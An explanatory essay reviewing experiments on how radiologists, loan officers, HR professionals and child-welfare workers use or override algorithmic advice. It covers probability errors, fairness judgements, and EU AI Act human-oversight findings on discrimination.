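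Suppose one in five patients with certain symptoms has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. A particular shadow on an X-ray is four times as common among patients who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. A model then gives the patient a high risk score because of the same shadow. If she treats the score as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80% instead of 50%. A loan officer makes the same mistake if she marks an applicant down for irregular income and then again for a low score that reflects the same income.

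This problem is harder to solve than confusing a true positive rate with precision. Natural frequencies wouldn't be enough, because the radiologist also has to know how far the model's evidence overlaps with her own. Of the studies here, this experiment most clearly supports the claim that people handle probabilities poorly when they work with an algorithm. It doesn't support the claim that people's idea of fairness gets in the way, because the radiologists only had to diagnose correctly.

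Agarwal and colleagues found that information about the patient's history improved the diagnoses, but extra information doesn't always justify overruling a model. Ge and colleagues also cite a study by Hoffman and colleagues of managers who hired staff with the help of a job test. Managers who seemed to go against the test's recommendations more often tended to make worse hires. If they had mainly been acting on useful private knowledge, their hires should have been better.

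### Professionals who oversee a discriminatory system

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, partly to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether oversight does this (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first had 528 other people act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of the proceeds of a loan to pay back.

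The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. They saw each applicant's sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and they earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. Some chose alone, while others had advice from either a "generic" system, which used all six characteristics and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" system, which left out sex and nationality. The researchers told people which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

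The fuller account, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, gives these average results:

| | No system | Fair system | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid on a loan of 100, chosen applicant | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repaid on a loan of 100, recommended applicant | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed, chosen applicant | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
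| Sums completed, recommended applicant | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Following the advice would have paid better, but people barely used it. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-rated one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The table probably overstates the gain from following the advice, because the researchers trained the systems on these same applicants and kept no separate set for testing.

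The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight doesn't prevent discrimination. That seems right, but the professionals may still have cared about fairness. They followed both systems so little that even a strong preference for fair advice would have been hard to detect.

The fairness ratings people gave afterwards are more troubling. Despite the warning, people with the generic system rated it about as fair as people with the fair system rated theirs. They may have forgotten the warning and so been unaware of the problem, or they may have disagreed with the researchers and thought it fair to use sex and nationality if these help to predict performance. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

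The systems' advice changed whom the professionals chose, even though they mostly ignored it. Without a system, they favoured women and Germans, although 51% had earlier said that they preferred men. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic system, Italians did worse. The conference paper also reports that professionals using the generic system discriminated against women instead of favouring them, while the fuller report finds this reversal among male professionals.

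The professionals had no information beyond what the generic system used, so missing information can't explain why they rejected the advice. Hidden skill can't explain it either, since those who chose alone did no better than if they had picked applicants at random. Their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either system as without one. Germans and Italians, for instance, tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These results are consistent with bias combined with distrust of algorithms.

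The researchers also held interviews and small workshops with 13 of the professionals, who said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. If that is typical, a developer could match a model to an officer's idea of fairness without changing her decisions.

The experiment provides little evidence about the formal criteria, because "fair" meant only that the system did not use sex or nationality. Such a system can still give men and women very different true positive rates. The researchers had first tried standard bias-reduction software but could not get satisfactory results on fairness measures for both characteristics at once.

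### When advice looks unfair

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) comes closest to testing whether people overrule an algorithm because they think it is unfair. Participants predicted people's occupations from short biographies with the help of an AI system, and an explanation highlighted the words behind its recommendation. The explanations affected how fair participants thought the system was, and those who thought it less fair were more likely to override it.

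But the explanations didn't help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose a system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. If people override 10% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, they reverse eight right recommendations and correct two wrong ones, which leaves 74 right decisions. If an explanation makes the system look unfair and they override 30% of each, they reverse 24 and correct six, which leaves 62.

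The explanation's effect on fairness between men and women depended on which words it highlighted. When it highlighted words that revealed someone's sex and had nothing to do with the job, people tended to override recommendations that followed gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, people accepted more mistakes that fit those stereotypes. A system can make such mistakes even if it uses only words that seem relevant. People who judge a system by its inputs, as the bail respondents did when they objected to the use of friends' arrest records, may therefore trust it when they shouldn't.

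This is evidence that fairness judgements can interfere with people's use of advice. People were judging the information behind a recommendation, which none of the equal-rate criteria measure. The interference made outcomes fairer in one case and less fair in the other, so it isn't always harmful.

To test the argument by Dolata and colleagues directly, researchers could find out which criterion each loan officer favours, randomly give her either a model that meets it or an equally accurate one that doesn't, and compare the final decisions. None of the studies described here did this. Green and Chen gave everyone the same score, and the Joint Research Centre varied what the system used without matching it to anyone's views.

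### Child-welfare workers who corrected the scores

People sometimes improve on an algorithm's advice. The best examples come from the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where staff see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval.

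The workers didn't know about the fault, so they must have noticed that some scores didn't fit the other facts they had. They had the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the professionals in Italy and Germany had only the characteristics that the system had already used. This difference may explain much of the difference in results. The workers' success in Allegheny County therefore doesn't prove that they understood probabilities better, since a worker can see that a low score doesn't fit a report of serious injuries without knowing the score's precision.

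In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied four years of decisions at the same hotline. If the agency had followed the tool alone, the gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the tool could not take into account. The main findings held when the researchers later repeated their analysis with updated data from the county.

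The workers had no equal-rate criterion to follow, but they brought decisions closer to demographic parity. Green and Chen's participants moved in the opposite direction, raising their estimates of Black defendants' risk. So people don't always add bias to a score, and they can bring decisions closer to a formal criterion without using a formula. It is harder to establish whether the workers also came closer to equal opportunity, because that requires knowing how many children in each group needed help, and an agency learns much less about the families it decides not to investigate.
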